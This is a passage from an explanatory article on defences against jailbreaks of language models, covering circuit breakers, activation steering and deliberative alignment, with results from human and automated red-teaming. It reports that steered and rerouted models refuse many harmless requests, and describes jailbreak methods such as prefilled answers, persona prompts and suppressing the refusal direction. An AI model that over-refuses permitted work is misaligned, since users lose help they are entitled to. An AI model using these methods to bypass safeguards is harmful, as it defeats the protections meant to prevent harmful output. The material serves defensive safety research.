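$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weights on rerouting and retaining were 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Training therefore starts by disrupting the harmful activations and gradually shifts weight toward preserving the rest.

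Zou and colleagues trained low-rank adapters instead of adjusting the model's weights directly. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA and training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. This restriction made training more stable and preserved more of the model's ordinary behaviour.

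The rerouting loss applied to layers 10 and 20, and adapters were added to every layer up to the 20th. The later layers were left unchanged and receive activations unlike any from their training, which is presumably why the output turns into nonsense. In some tests, the activations changed direction while the model was still processing harmful text supplied by the testers. In others, the model began a harmful answer, but its output turned to gibberish before revealing any harmful information.

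Training took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. R2D2, the adversarial training method from *HarmBench*, needed 384 times as much GPU time. Most of the saving comes from not searching for attacks.

### How it compared with adversarial training in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested rerouting on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using requests from *HarmBench*. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with MT-Bench scores in the last row. AutoDAN and TAP-T are automated attacks that produce readable prompts. The last three attacks need more access than an ordinary chat user has, because they write the opening of the model's answer or alter its input embeddings or activations.

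| Attack | Mistral, refusal training | Mistral, rerouting | Mistral, R2D2 | Llama 3, refusal training | Llama 3, rerouting | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
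| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| **MT-Bench (out of 10)** | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |

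On Mistral, rerouting did better than R2D2 against every attack tested except translated requests and GCG, the attack used to train R2D2, where R2D2 did better. Rerouting's lead was often wide, and was widest against TAP-T and against prefilled answers, where the attacker skips past the point at which a model would normally refuse.

The comparison exaggerates how much adversarial training reduces ordinary ability. Besides adversarial training, the R2D2 model had received only supervised fine-tuning, whereas rerouting started from Mistral's finished chat model, which scored 7.60 on MT-Bench. R2D2 scored half a point lower than a more comparable model. Rerouting still had a smaller effect, lowering its starting model's score by less than a tenth of a point.

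In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the published versions of both models on eight sets of attacks and harmful requests. Rerouting still did better on average, but by a smaller margin, letting through 11.7% compared with 23.1% for R2D2. R2D2 did better on GCG and on some sets of readable prompts. On one collection of ready-made jailbreaks, it let through 3.5%, compared with 24.3% for rerouting.

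Zou and colleagues also tried rerouting on a model that reads images and on a model that calls software tools. When shown images optimised to elicit harmful help, the image-reading model complied 14.3% of the time, down from 91.0%. A safety instruction in the prompt gave no protection, with compliance at 96.2%. The tool-calling model was tested on 100 requests for harmful actions. When the testers forced it to begin its reply with a tool call, it complied with 14% of the requests, down from 82%. It remained as good as before at ordinary tool use.

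They also varied the parts of the method, measuring the average success rate of six attacks on Llama 3:

- Leaving out the harmful answers without requests raised the rate from 2.5% to 5.8%.
- Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it to 0.6%, but the model lost some of its general ability.
- Pushing harmful activations toward a random direction, in place of a right angle to the original, gave 9.7% in the one variant that trained successfully. RMU's loss failed to train at all on Llama 3. On Mistral it worked and gave lower success rates than rerouting, with a lower MT-Bench score.

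In a further experiment, a separate model was trained on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted requests in its own category well, and protection carried over to other categories better when the training category was broad, such as illegal activities, than when it was narrow, such as cybercrime. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which subjects to cover, but doesn't have to train against particular attacks.

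The table's last column shows Cygnet, Gray Swan's version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breaking with other ways of controlling activations. Cygnet scored higher than the original Llama 3 on MT-Bench, and eight of the nine attacks never succeeded against it.

### Harmless requests about sensitive subjects

Whether rerouting makes a model refuse too many harmless requests depends on the requests used to test it. The effect was small on the 500 real requests that Zou and colleagues took from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. By comparison, the R2D2 model refused 10.6% of the requests and Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6%.

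Within days of the model's publication, *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reported a very different result on prompts from *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025), a benchmark built to provoke over-refusal. Refusals rose from 4% for the original Llama 3 to 38.5% for the rerouted one. Yousefpour and colleagues tested harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The original model answered 92.0% of them, and the published rerouted model answered 52.4%.

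Both sets of results can be right. Most everyday requests are about subjects like cooking, code or homework, so a model can handle nearly all of them while failing badly on harmless questions about drugs, disease or weapons, which matter a good deal to nurses, novelists and security staff. The later study found no harm from rerouting on XSTest, another standard test of over-refusal, but the retain set included XSTest, so the model had already trained on it.

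The over-refusal also inflates the robustness figures. A model that refuses anything suspicious will resist more attacks, but a developer could get the same effect by making an ordinary filter stricter. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement on Llama 3 came from over-refusal.

Better training data seems able to reduce refusals of harmless prompts. When Yousefpour and colleagues retrained Llama 3 with the rerouting loss on their own data, it answered 89.2% of the harmless prompts, with an average attack success rate of 8.6%, compared with 8.0% for the published model. It helped that their training data included harmless prompts from the same source as the test. On Mistral, the same change raised helpful answers from 82.0% to 97.6%, but attack success also rose, from 11.7% to 19.2%.

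### Stronger tests

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack with a few improvements and succeeded on every request against both rerouted models, where Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6%. They generated up to 20 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. The same attack also completely defeated three ordinary models, so the result does not reveal a weakness specific to rerouting, but it does show that rerouting added no lasting protection against this kind of attacker. The attack requires the model's weights, so it matters much more for open models than for those available only through a company's chat interface.

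Human attackers did well without any such access. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers talked to defended versions of Llama 3 over several turns. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests. Each person had 30 minutes per request, and reviewers checked their successes. The table also gives the share of requests on which at least one of six automated attacks succeeded.

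| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Six automated attacks together | People, over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Refusal training that continues deep into an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Rerouting was by far the strongest of the three defences against human attackers, and it beat a form of adversarial training by 24 percentage points. This is probably the best evidence that disrupting harmful activations can protect a model better than searching for attacks. But it is only one comparison, and successful attacks on the rerouted model took less time on average (13.9 minutes, compared with 17.3).

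The red-teamers jailbroke Cygnet on 70.4% of requests, even though the original tests had found almost no successful attacks. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, since the system prompts may have differed. Zou and colleagues had also limited their claims to single-turn conversations. But Cygnet had looked much safer than plain rerouting in the automated tests and proved easier for people to jailbreak, so those tests ranked the two incorrectly.

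The red-teamers also complained about using the rerouted model. One gibberish reply made the rest of the conversation incoherent, so they had to go back or start again. Some found that the model broke down on harmless questions related to a forbidden subject. Cygnet recovered better after an interruption, although Gray Swan's own chat page ended the conversation when one occurred.

In a wider re-evaluation of defences in 2025, Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive attack that had a 100% success rate against rerouting on *HarmBench* requests. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar attack on its own circuit-broken models, with results that depended heavily on the judge. For Llama 3, 98.0% of attacks succeeded according to one judge, almost the same as without the defence. Under a stricter judge, which checked for usable instructions, the defence reduced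 the success rate from 66.3% to 12.7%. For Qwen3 8B, a newer model, the rate under the stricter judge fell only from 60.0% to 44.4%.

The disagreement makes sense because a rerouted model may accept the request, stay on the subject for a sentence or two and then become incoherent, and some judges will count that as harmful. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern under a strong gradient attack, where many answers counted as successful began to stutter and were mostly unusable. Rerouting may therefore leave an attacker with less usable output than the attack success rate suggests, at least on some models.

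### Is it really an alternative?

Zou and colleagues present circuit breaking as an "attack-agnostic" alternative to adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues classify it as "training against existing attacks", along with two defences against prompt injection. They say all three generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data, so their criticism of training on attacks prepared in advance is also directed at circuit breaking.

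The circuit breaker set used for rerouting consists of harmful requests and answers, with no collection of jailbreaks. The closest it comes to an attack is including harmful answers without their requests, which bypasses the model's refusal much as a prefilled answer does. However, Zou and colleagues chose their settings using static attacks from *HarmBench*, so attacks had some influence on the finished model.

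The deeper objection survives the correction. Rerouting lacks the inner maximum of the min-max problem and solves a simpler one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\left[L(\theta, x)\right]$$

Here D is the fixed set of harmful texts. Training reduces the average loss over D, but it doesn't include a search for prompts that lead to harmful text through activations that the texts in D don't produce. If the activations really are independent of the attack, no such prompts exist, so the search is unnecessary.

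The evidence is against full independence. Simko and colleagues point out that a plain harmful request may not put a model with good refusals into the state that a successful attack would. Their method, described below, also searches for activations that lead to harmful answers and trains on them. It was considerably more robust than the earlier methods, which suggests that a fixed set of harmful texts doesn't cover everything an attack could reach.

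Rerouting is still an alternative to adversarial training because it doesn't search for attacks, and it takes much less compute. The label "attack-agnostic" accurately describes how it trains a model, but is little help in predicting which attacks it will stop. Li and colleagues apply the same label to latent adversarial training because that method isn't fitted to any one attack either.

### Successors that reshape the activations more carefully

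Rerouting tells the model to abandon the old direction for harmful text but doesn't give it a new one. Most later methods supply a destination. Representation bending, from Yousefpour and colleagues, uses a loss with four terms. Let v<sub>s</sub> be the difference between the trained and original models' activations on safe text, v<sub>u</sub> the same difference on unsafe text, and A<sub>u</sub> the trained model's activations on a group of unsafe prompts:

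$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\| - \alpha\|v_u\| - \beta\,\cos(A_u) + \gamma\,\text{KL}$$

The first term keeps activations on safe text close to their original values, and the second pushes activations on unsafe text away from theirs. The third makes activations on different unsafe prompts resemble one another, which steers the model toward a consistent refusal rather than random gibberish. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities on safe text have drifted from the original model's.

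On Llama 3, this reduced the average attack success rate to 3.1%, and the model still answered 89.2% of the harmless prompts that had caused problems for the published rerouted model. But the second term of the loss has no lower bound. Rerouting stops pushing the unsafe activations once they are at a right angle to their original direction, whereas this loss can keep falling for as long as they move away. Simko and colleagues found that this makes training difficult to control, and Yousefpour and colleagues describe their method as sometimes sensitive to its settings.

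Simko and colleagues avoid the runaway by comparing distances. Let c be the average of the trained model's activations on a batch of harmful texts. For each harmful text, with original activations a and trained activations a′, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\left(0,\; d(a', c) - d(a', a) + m\right)$$

If the margin m is 2 and a′ is 1 away from the average and 2 away from its old position, the loss is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so training continues. Training stops once a′ is at least 2 farther from its old position than from the average. A corresponding loss keeps harmless activations close to their original positions and away from c. The rerouting loss is a simplified special case that lacks the parts that group harmful activations together and separate them from harmless ones.

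They then add back the search for attacks, which rerouting had left out. During training, they insert a small attacking network at a randomly chosen layer and train it to alter the activations so that the model gives harmful answers. They train the model on these altered activations and update the attacking network from time to time as the model changes. This is a form of adversarial training with a different loss. On Llama 3, it reduced the success rate of embedding attacks from 29% to 5%, and that of a newer attack related to GCG from 14% to 0%. The most robust circuit breaker in this line of work is therefore a hybrid of rerouting and adversarial training, though its low figure for embedding attacks deserves little weight because the first such figure did not hold up.

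### Changing what a failure contains

*Training with Honeypots* assumes that some attacks will succeed and tries to make the resulting answers useless. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy system that wastes an intruder's time. Here it is an answer that stays on the harmful subject and looks like compliance but contains no workable instructions. An uncensored model wrote the example honeypots. A group of common automated judges flagged 90.6% of them as harmful, close to the 93.3% for truly harmful answers. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how usable the answers were, human readers gave the honeypots 1.50 and the harmful answers 3.38.

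Training penalises both kinds of answer but ranks the honeypot as the lesser evil. If y<sub>p</sub> is a honeypot and y<sub>h</sub> a harmful answer to the same request x, the extra loss is:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[s(y_p) - s(y_h) - m\right]\right), \qquad s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The score s is the average log-probability per token, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the honeypot is much more probable than the harmful answer.

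Simko and colleagues warn that combining this with circuit breaking may teach the model to shift its harmful representations without making the harmful outputs much less likely. Each loss allows this. The preference loss, for example, depends only on the gap between two scores, so a harmful answer can remain quite probable as long as the honeypot is more probable.

The rerouting loss depends only on the angle between the original and new activations, so a low loss doesn't prove that the harmful text has become unlikely. For example, if the vector (3, 4, 0) changes to (3, 4, 100), the cosine between them is 25/(5 × 100.1), or about 0.05. The loss has almost vanished, but later layers can still use the original 3 and 4. Real models rescale their activations between layers, which would shrink those two numbers, and the gibberish that rerouted models produce suggests that training usually does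 more damage than this. However, Zou and colleagues observed that activations often grew much longer when a circuit breaker was triggered, as the vector does in this example.

The remedy is to control the probability directly. Simko and colleagues add a penalty whenever a harmful answer or a honeypot becomes more probable than a set threshold:

$$L_{\text{threshold}} = \max\left(0,\; \tau + s(y)\right)^2$$

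Because s(y) is negative, the penalty disappears once the average log-probability falls below −τ. The penalty was also tested as a defence without circuit breaking.

Honeypots lowered the average attack success rate in seven of eight combinations of model, defence and attack, and reduced scores on ordinary benchmarks by at most about 1.5 points. On Qwen3 with circuit breaking, the adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 72.8% to 55.1% when averaged across four judges, and from 44.4% to 8.3% on the judge that checked for usable instructions. Human ratings of how usable the answers were fell from 1.95 to 0.84.

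The exception was circuit breaking on Llama 3, where honeypots raised the adaptive attacker's average success rate from 47.4% to 54.6% and the share of usable answers from 12.7% to 20.0%. The researchers had chosen the strongest honeypot preference because it worked best in tests against embedding attacks, but it seems to have been a poor choice against an attacker who works with text. In separate tests without circuit breaking, attacks succeeded more often with the strongest preference than with none (66.4% compared with 58.1%), but the share of successes that contained usable instructions fell from 58.1% to 43.2%.

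## Steering activations while the model runs

Activation steering edits a model's activations while the model is answering, instead of permanently changing its weights as rerouting and its successors do. The developer can therefore switch it on for one prompt and off for the next, or change its strength, without retraining.

### Finding a refusal direction

Most of this work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and in each one found a single direction in the activations that largely controls whether the model refuses. To find it, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model and subtracted one mean activation from the other:

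$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions just before the answer begins, then kept the vector that worked best on separate prompts. Steering adds this vector to the activation h of every token at the chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength.

Suppose activations have just two numbers. If harmful instructions average (3, 2) and harmless ones (1, 1), then v is the difference, (2, 1). A jailbreak might disguise a harmful request so that its activation is (1.5, 1). We can score how far an activation lies along v by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The average harmful instruction scores 8, the average harmless one 3 and the disguised request 4. If the model refuses only requests that score above 6, it answers the disguised one. Steering with α = 1 adds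 v to that request's activation, giving (3.5, 2), which scores 9, so the model refuses.

The same step also moves the average harmless instruction from 3 to 8, so the model refuses that too. With α = 0.5, every score rises by 2.5. The model then refuses the disguised request and still answers the average harmless one, but it also refuses any harmless request that had scored above 3.5. In this simple picture, steering every prompt has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold, so it can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones any better than the model already did.

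Steering real models toward refusal can also make them refuse safe requests. One steered model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might be dangerous. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to Llama 3.1 8B's activations on every prompt. This stopped every attack in seven collections, but the share of safe prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. Arditi and colleagues also found that suppressing the refusal direction largely disables refusal, so the direction interests attackers as well as defenders.

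### Turning up a single feature

A difference of means may capture more than refusal, since harmful and harmless prompts differ in other ways too. A sparse autoencoder is a more precise tool. This second network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and each feature ideally stands for one concept.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. They looked at the features active during a single refusal, chose the one that raised refusals most consistently, and held it at a high value throughout every answer. At the stronger of two settings, refusals of unsafe prompts in one collection rose from 58.3% to 96.0%, and the success rate of a multi-turn attack fell from 55.9% to 32.6%.

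Steering also raised refusals of safe prompts in the same collection from 6.0% to 68.4%. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 36.0% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 82.5% to 35.6% on school maths problems. The researchers found no refusals among the test answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. A safety instruction in the prompt did slightly better than steering against the multi-turn attack (29.4%) and barely changed the MMLU score, but it stopped fewer of the single-turn prompts.

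To test whether the refusal feature itself caused the loss of general ability, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. General ability fell by similar or larger amounts, and the model once credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from holding any feature at an extreme value. A larger autoencoder with more precise features might do less harm, but the more obvious remedy is to steer only on prompts that need it.

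### Steering only suspicious prompts

Conditional activation steering (CAST), from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, uses a second vector c to decide whether to add the first. They derived c from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless ones. The rule is:

$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \cos\left(h,\, \text{proj}_c h\right)$$

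Here proj<sub>c</sub>h is the part of h that lies along c. The switch f is 1 if s falls on the harmful side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. A search over layers and thresholds finds the setting that best separates the two sets of prompts.

On 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, CAST raised Qwen 1.5's refusals of harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 2.2%. For Hermes 2 Pro, refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. But the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as those used to build the condition vector c. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST on maths problems, accuracy was zero on all three of their models. They think the maths problems met the condition meant to detect harmful prompts, which triggered refusals.

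AlphaSteer, their own method, replaces the switch with a matrix that computes a different steering vector for each prompt:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h, \qquad \Delta = \tilde{\Delta} P$$

The matrix P deletes the part of h that lies in directions harmless prompts use. If harmless activations all look like (2, 0) or (5, 0), P deletes the first number and keeps the second. A harmless prompt then has nothing left to steer with, however large λ is, while a harmful prompt at (2, 3) still has its 3. The other matrix turns whatever remains of a harmful activation into the refusal vector. With harmful activations as the columns of H and copies of the refusal vector as the columns of R, training solves:

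$$\min_{\tilde{\Delta}} \; \|\tilde{\Delta} P H - R\| + \beta\,\|\tilde{\Delta} P\|$$

The second term keeps the matrix small to prevent overfitting. The guarantee for harmless prompts is only approximate, because real harmless prompts use almost every direction a little and AlphaSteer treats the least-used directions as unused.

The table gives Sheng and colleagues' results on Qwen 2.5 7B, with the attack success rate averaged over seven static attacks on 100 harmful questions.

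| Defence | Attack success rate | Safe prompts answered | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| CAST | 32.7% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Representation rerouting | 13.4% | 72.8% | 17% |
| AlphaSteer | 2.7% | 95.6% | 95% |

These figures probably make AlphaSteer look better than it is. Rerouting had almost no effect on general ability when its inventors tested it on other models, so the drop to 17% suggests that this comparison used a poorly tuned version. Researchers with competing methods also get worse results from AlphaSteer than its inventors do. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a better trade-off for its own method on three models, and reports that AlphaSteer reduced ability the most on Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the table.

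In an independent test, *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that steered models could refuse many harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks while their MMLU scores stayed nearly unchanged. For each of eight open models, the team collected 50 jailbreaks that had worked on that model. For each jailbreak, they wrote 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours, half with the same structure as the original and half reusing its alarming words. The main tests, on four of the models, covered AlphaSteer, CAST, steering on every prompt, and AdaSteer, which varies the steering strength with a measure of harmfulness. MMLU can miss these refusals because most of its questions look nothing like a harmful request, and conditional steering is likely to go wrong on harmless prompts that do. Rerouting had the same problem with harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

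A better condition for when to steer seems to help against some attacks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes gated refusal steering that cut one attack's success rate from 98.2% to 3.3%. It also cut the success rate of a separate, optimised attack from 97.5% to 6.5%, while CAST didn't reduce that rate at all.

### Keeping the model in character

Many jailbreaks ask a model to play a character who would comply. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They took each model's mean activation when it answered as itself and subtracted its mean activation when it fully played a character. A model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, shows how close it is to its usual character. Steering toward the usual character reduced harmful answers without many extra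 refusals, because the models mostly still engaged with the question but answered harmlessly.

Activation capping applies this only when the model has drifted. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum score along it, the rule is:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\left(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

With τ = 5, an activation that scores 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the score to 5. An activation that scores 7 stays as it is. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of scores from 912,000 sample answers, which is about where the model's ordinary answers fall. They applied the cap at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

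On 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without steering, these jailbreaks had succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so many still succeeded with capping. The axis is also limited in what it can detect. A model playing an angel is about as far from its usual character as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A jailbreak without role-play may not move the model along the axis at all.

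### JBShield and its rebuilt version

*JBShield* (2025) tracks a "toxic" direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" direction, which separates jailbreaks from the same harmful requests asked plainly. The detecting version flags a prompt when its scores on both directions pass their thresholds. The adjusting version strengthens the toxic concept if detected, so that the model recognises the harm, and weakens the jailbreak concept if detected. The original tests included adaptive attacks, and JBShield reportedly reduced the success rate of one to 0% on Llama 3 8B.

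In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a stronger adaptive attack. At the standard calibration, it succeeded in up to 53.4% of completed attempts against the detecting version of JBShield and 30.7% against the adjusting version. They attribute this to JBShield's design, which reads each concept at a single layer and needs both scores to be high.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), drops steering altogether and only detects. It measures the cosine between the refusal direction and the model's activations at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives a "fingerprint" of 15 numbers. From 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, it learns what each kind's fingerprints normally look like. It then measures how far a new fingerprint x is from each group, using the Mahalanobis distance:

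$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where μ is the group's mean and Σ its covariance, which describes how the 15 numbers vary together. For a single number, this is just the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Suppose harmless prompts average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and harmful ones average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A prompt at 0.3 is five standard deviations from the first group and four from the second. RTV takes the smaller distance, 4, and flags the prompt if that exceeds a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts.

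RTV therefore looks for prompts that resemble neither group. It lets plain harmful requests through and relies on the model's refusal training to handle them. Its advantage over JBShield is that it needs no examples of jailbreaks. JBShield needs 30 from each family of attack and requires knowing which family a prompt belongs to.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield, but only 81% when its false positive rate was lowered to 1%. Of nine standard attacks, it caught every prompt from five and 96% from a sixth. It did worse than JBShield on the other three, catching 88% of prompts from GCG (JBShield caught 98%), 72% from AutoDAN (97%) and 58% from PAIR (77%). Attackers who knew exactly how RTV worked had a best success rate of 7%, and they needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's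 two aims, since weakening refusal also disturbs the fingerprint.

That is a good result for a detector under adaptive attack, but the tests were narrow. They all used Llama 3 8B, and the adaptive attackers could only append a string of tokens to the request. PAIR's fluent prompts evade RTV 42% of the time even though they aren't designed to evade it, so an attacker who adapted fluent prompts to RTV would probably succeed much more often than 7% of the time.

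### Whether harmfulness has a stable direction

All these methods rely on a direction found on one set of prompts keeping its meaning when the topic, language or attack changes. Across topics, this holds well enough to be useful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals caused by a model's lack of ability. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

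The single direction may partly reflect how developers train models to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to suppress. If so, a vector that works on today's models may capture less of refusal in models trained differently.

Evidence is mixed on whether steering directions carry over between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) cites one study that found nearly parallel refusal directions in 14 languages and another that found only a weak English refusal signal in four African languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris recomputed the Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate English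 runs had a cosine of 0.969. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary answers scored below the English cap, so capping would alter answers that had not drifted.

These differences affected behaviour less than one would expect from the cosines. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the usual character in nine languages, using each language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points. An English direction may therefore work reasonably well in other languages, even those that need a different threshold.

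The assumption is least reliable under attack, because attacks can change refusal and harmfulness separately. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that models encode the two in different directions and may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) observed this when an attacker supplies the opening of the model's answer. Both signals weakened as the opening grew longer, but refusal fell to the level of a harmless prompt while harmfulness stayed detectable.

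J-Anchor uses this difference. It records both signals just before the attacker's opening begins, sets a target from the stronger one, and restores refusal whenever it falls below the target. If the target is 4 and refusal has dropped to 1, it adds 3. This substantially reduced attack success on four open models and largely preserved their answers to harmless prompts. The method steers only if the refusal or harmfulness signal was present at the start, so it does not protect against a request disguised well enough to raise neither.

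## Reasoning about a request before answering

A reasoning model has a further chance to recognize a disguised request because it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a user encoded a request in a simple cipher and added instructions meant to make the model comply. The model, o1, decoded the request in its chain of thought, found that the user wanted help hiding from the police, checked this against OpenAI's rules and refused.

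Paraphrasing needs a second model to uncover a disguised request, but a reasoning model can uncover it and check it against the rules in one pass. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and reasoning partly protects against this weakness because the model can change course before the answer begins. Researchers disagree about how often models do this.

### Deliberative alignment

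OpenAI blames both jailbreaks and over-refusal on two features of earlier training. Models had to answer immediately, and they had to work out the rules from labelled examples without ever reading them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train o1, teaches the model the text of the rules and how to reason about them:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
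2. It takes requests that are already sorted into safety categories and puts the written policy for each category in the system prompt. The model reasons about each request with the policy in view, then answers.
3. A judge model that can see the policy filters out bad examples. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers requests without seeing the policy. A judge that does see it scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

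Suppose the privacy policy allows a model to give an official's office address but not a home address, and a user asks where to write to the mayor. With the policy in its context, the model reasons that an office address is allowed and gives the address of the town hall. The fine-tuning data includes the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the rule, so the model has to learn the rule to reproduce the reasoning.

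Write x for a request from a fixed collection D, s for the policy that applies to it, c for the chain of thought and y for the answer. The supervised stage is then:

$$(c, y) \sim p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s, x), \qquad \min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\left[\log p_\theta(c, y \mid x)\right]$$

The policy s helps to produce the examples but is missing from the prompt during training. It returns in reinforcement learning as part of the judge's score R:

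$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D,\; (c, y) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y, s)\right]$$

Neither formula includes adversarial training's inner search for attack prompts. Reinforcement learning explores different answers from the model, not different prompts from an attacker. A developer could include known jailbreaks in D, but these attacks would stay fixed during training. Developers hope that a model that knows the rules can recognise a forbidden request in a form it has never seen.

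Older methods also used written rules. In constitutional AI, for example, a model grades answers against a list of principles. But these methods used the rules only to produce the grades, and the model being trained never learned their text.

Deliberative alignment trains a model on chains of thought that explain why a request falls under a rule, not why the rule exists. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the method works well against jailbreaks but compares it to telling someone to slow down and follow the manual. That helps only if the manual is right and the person shares its aims.

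### Results from 2024 and 2025

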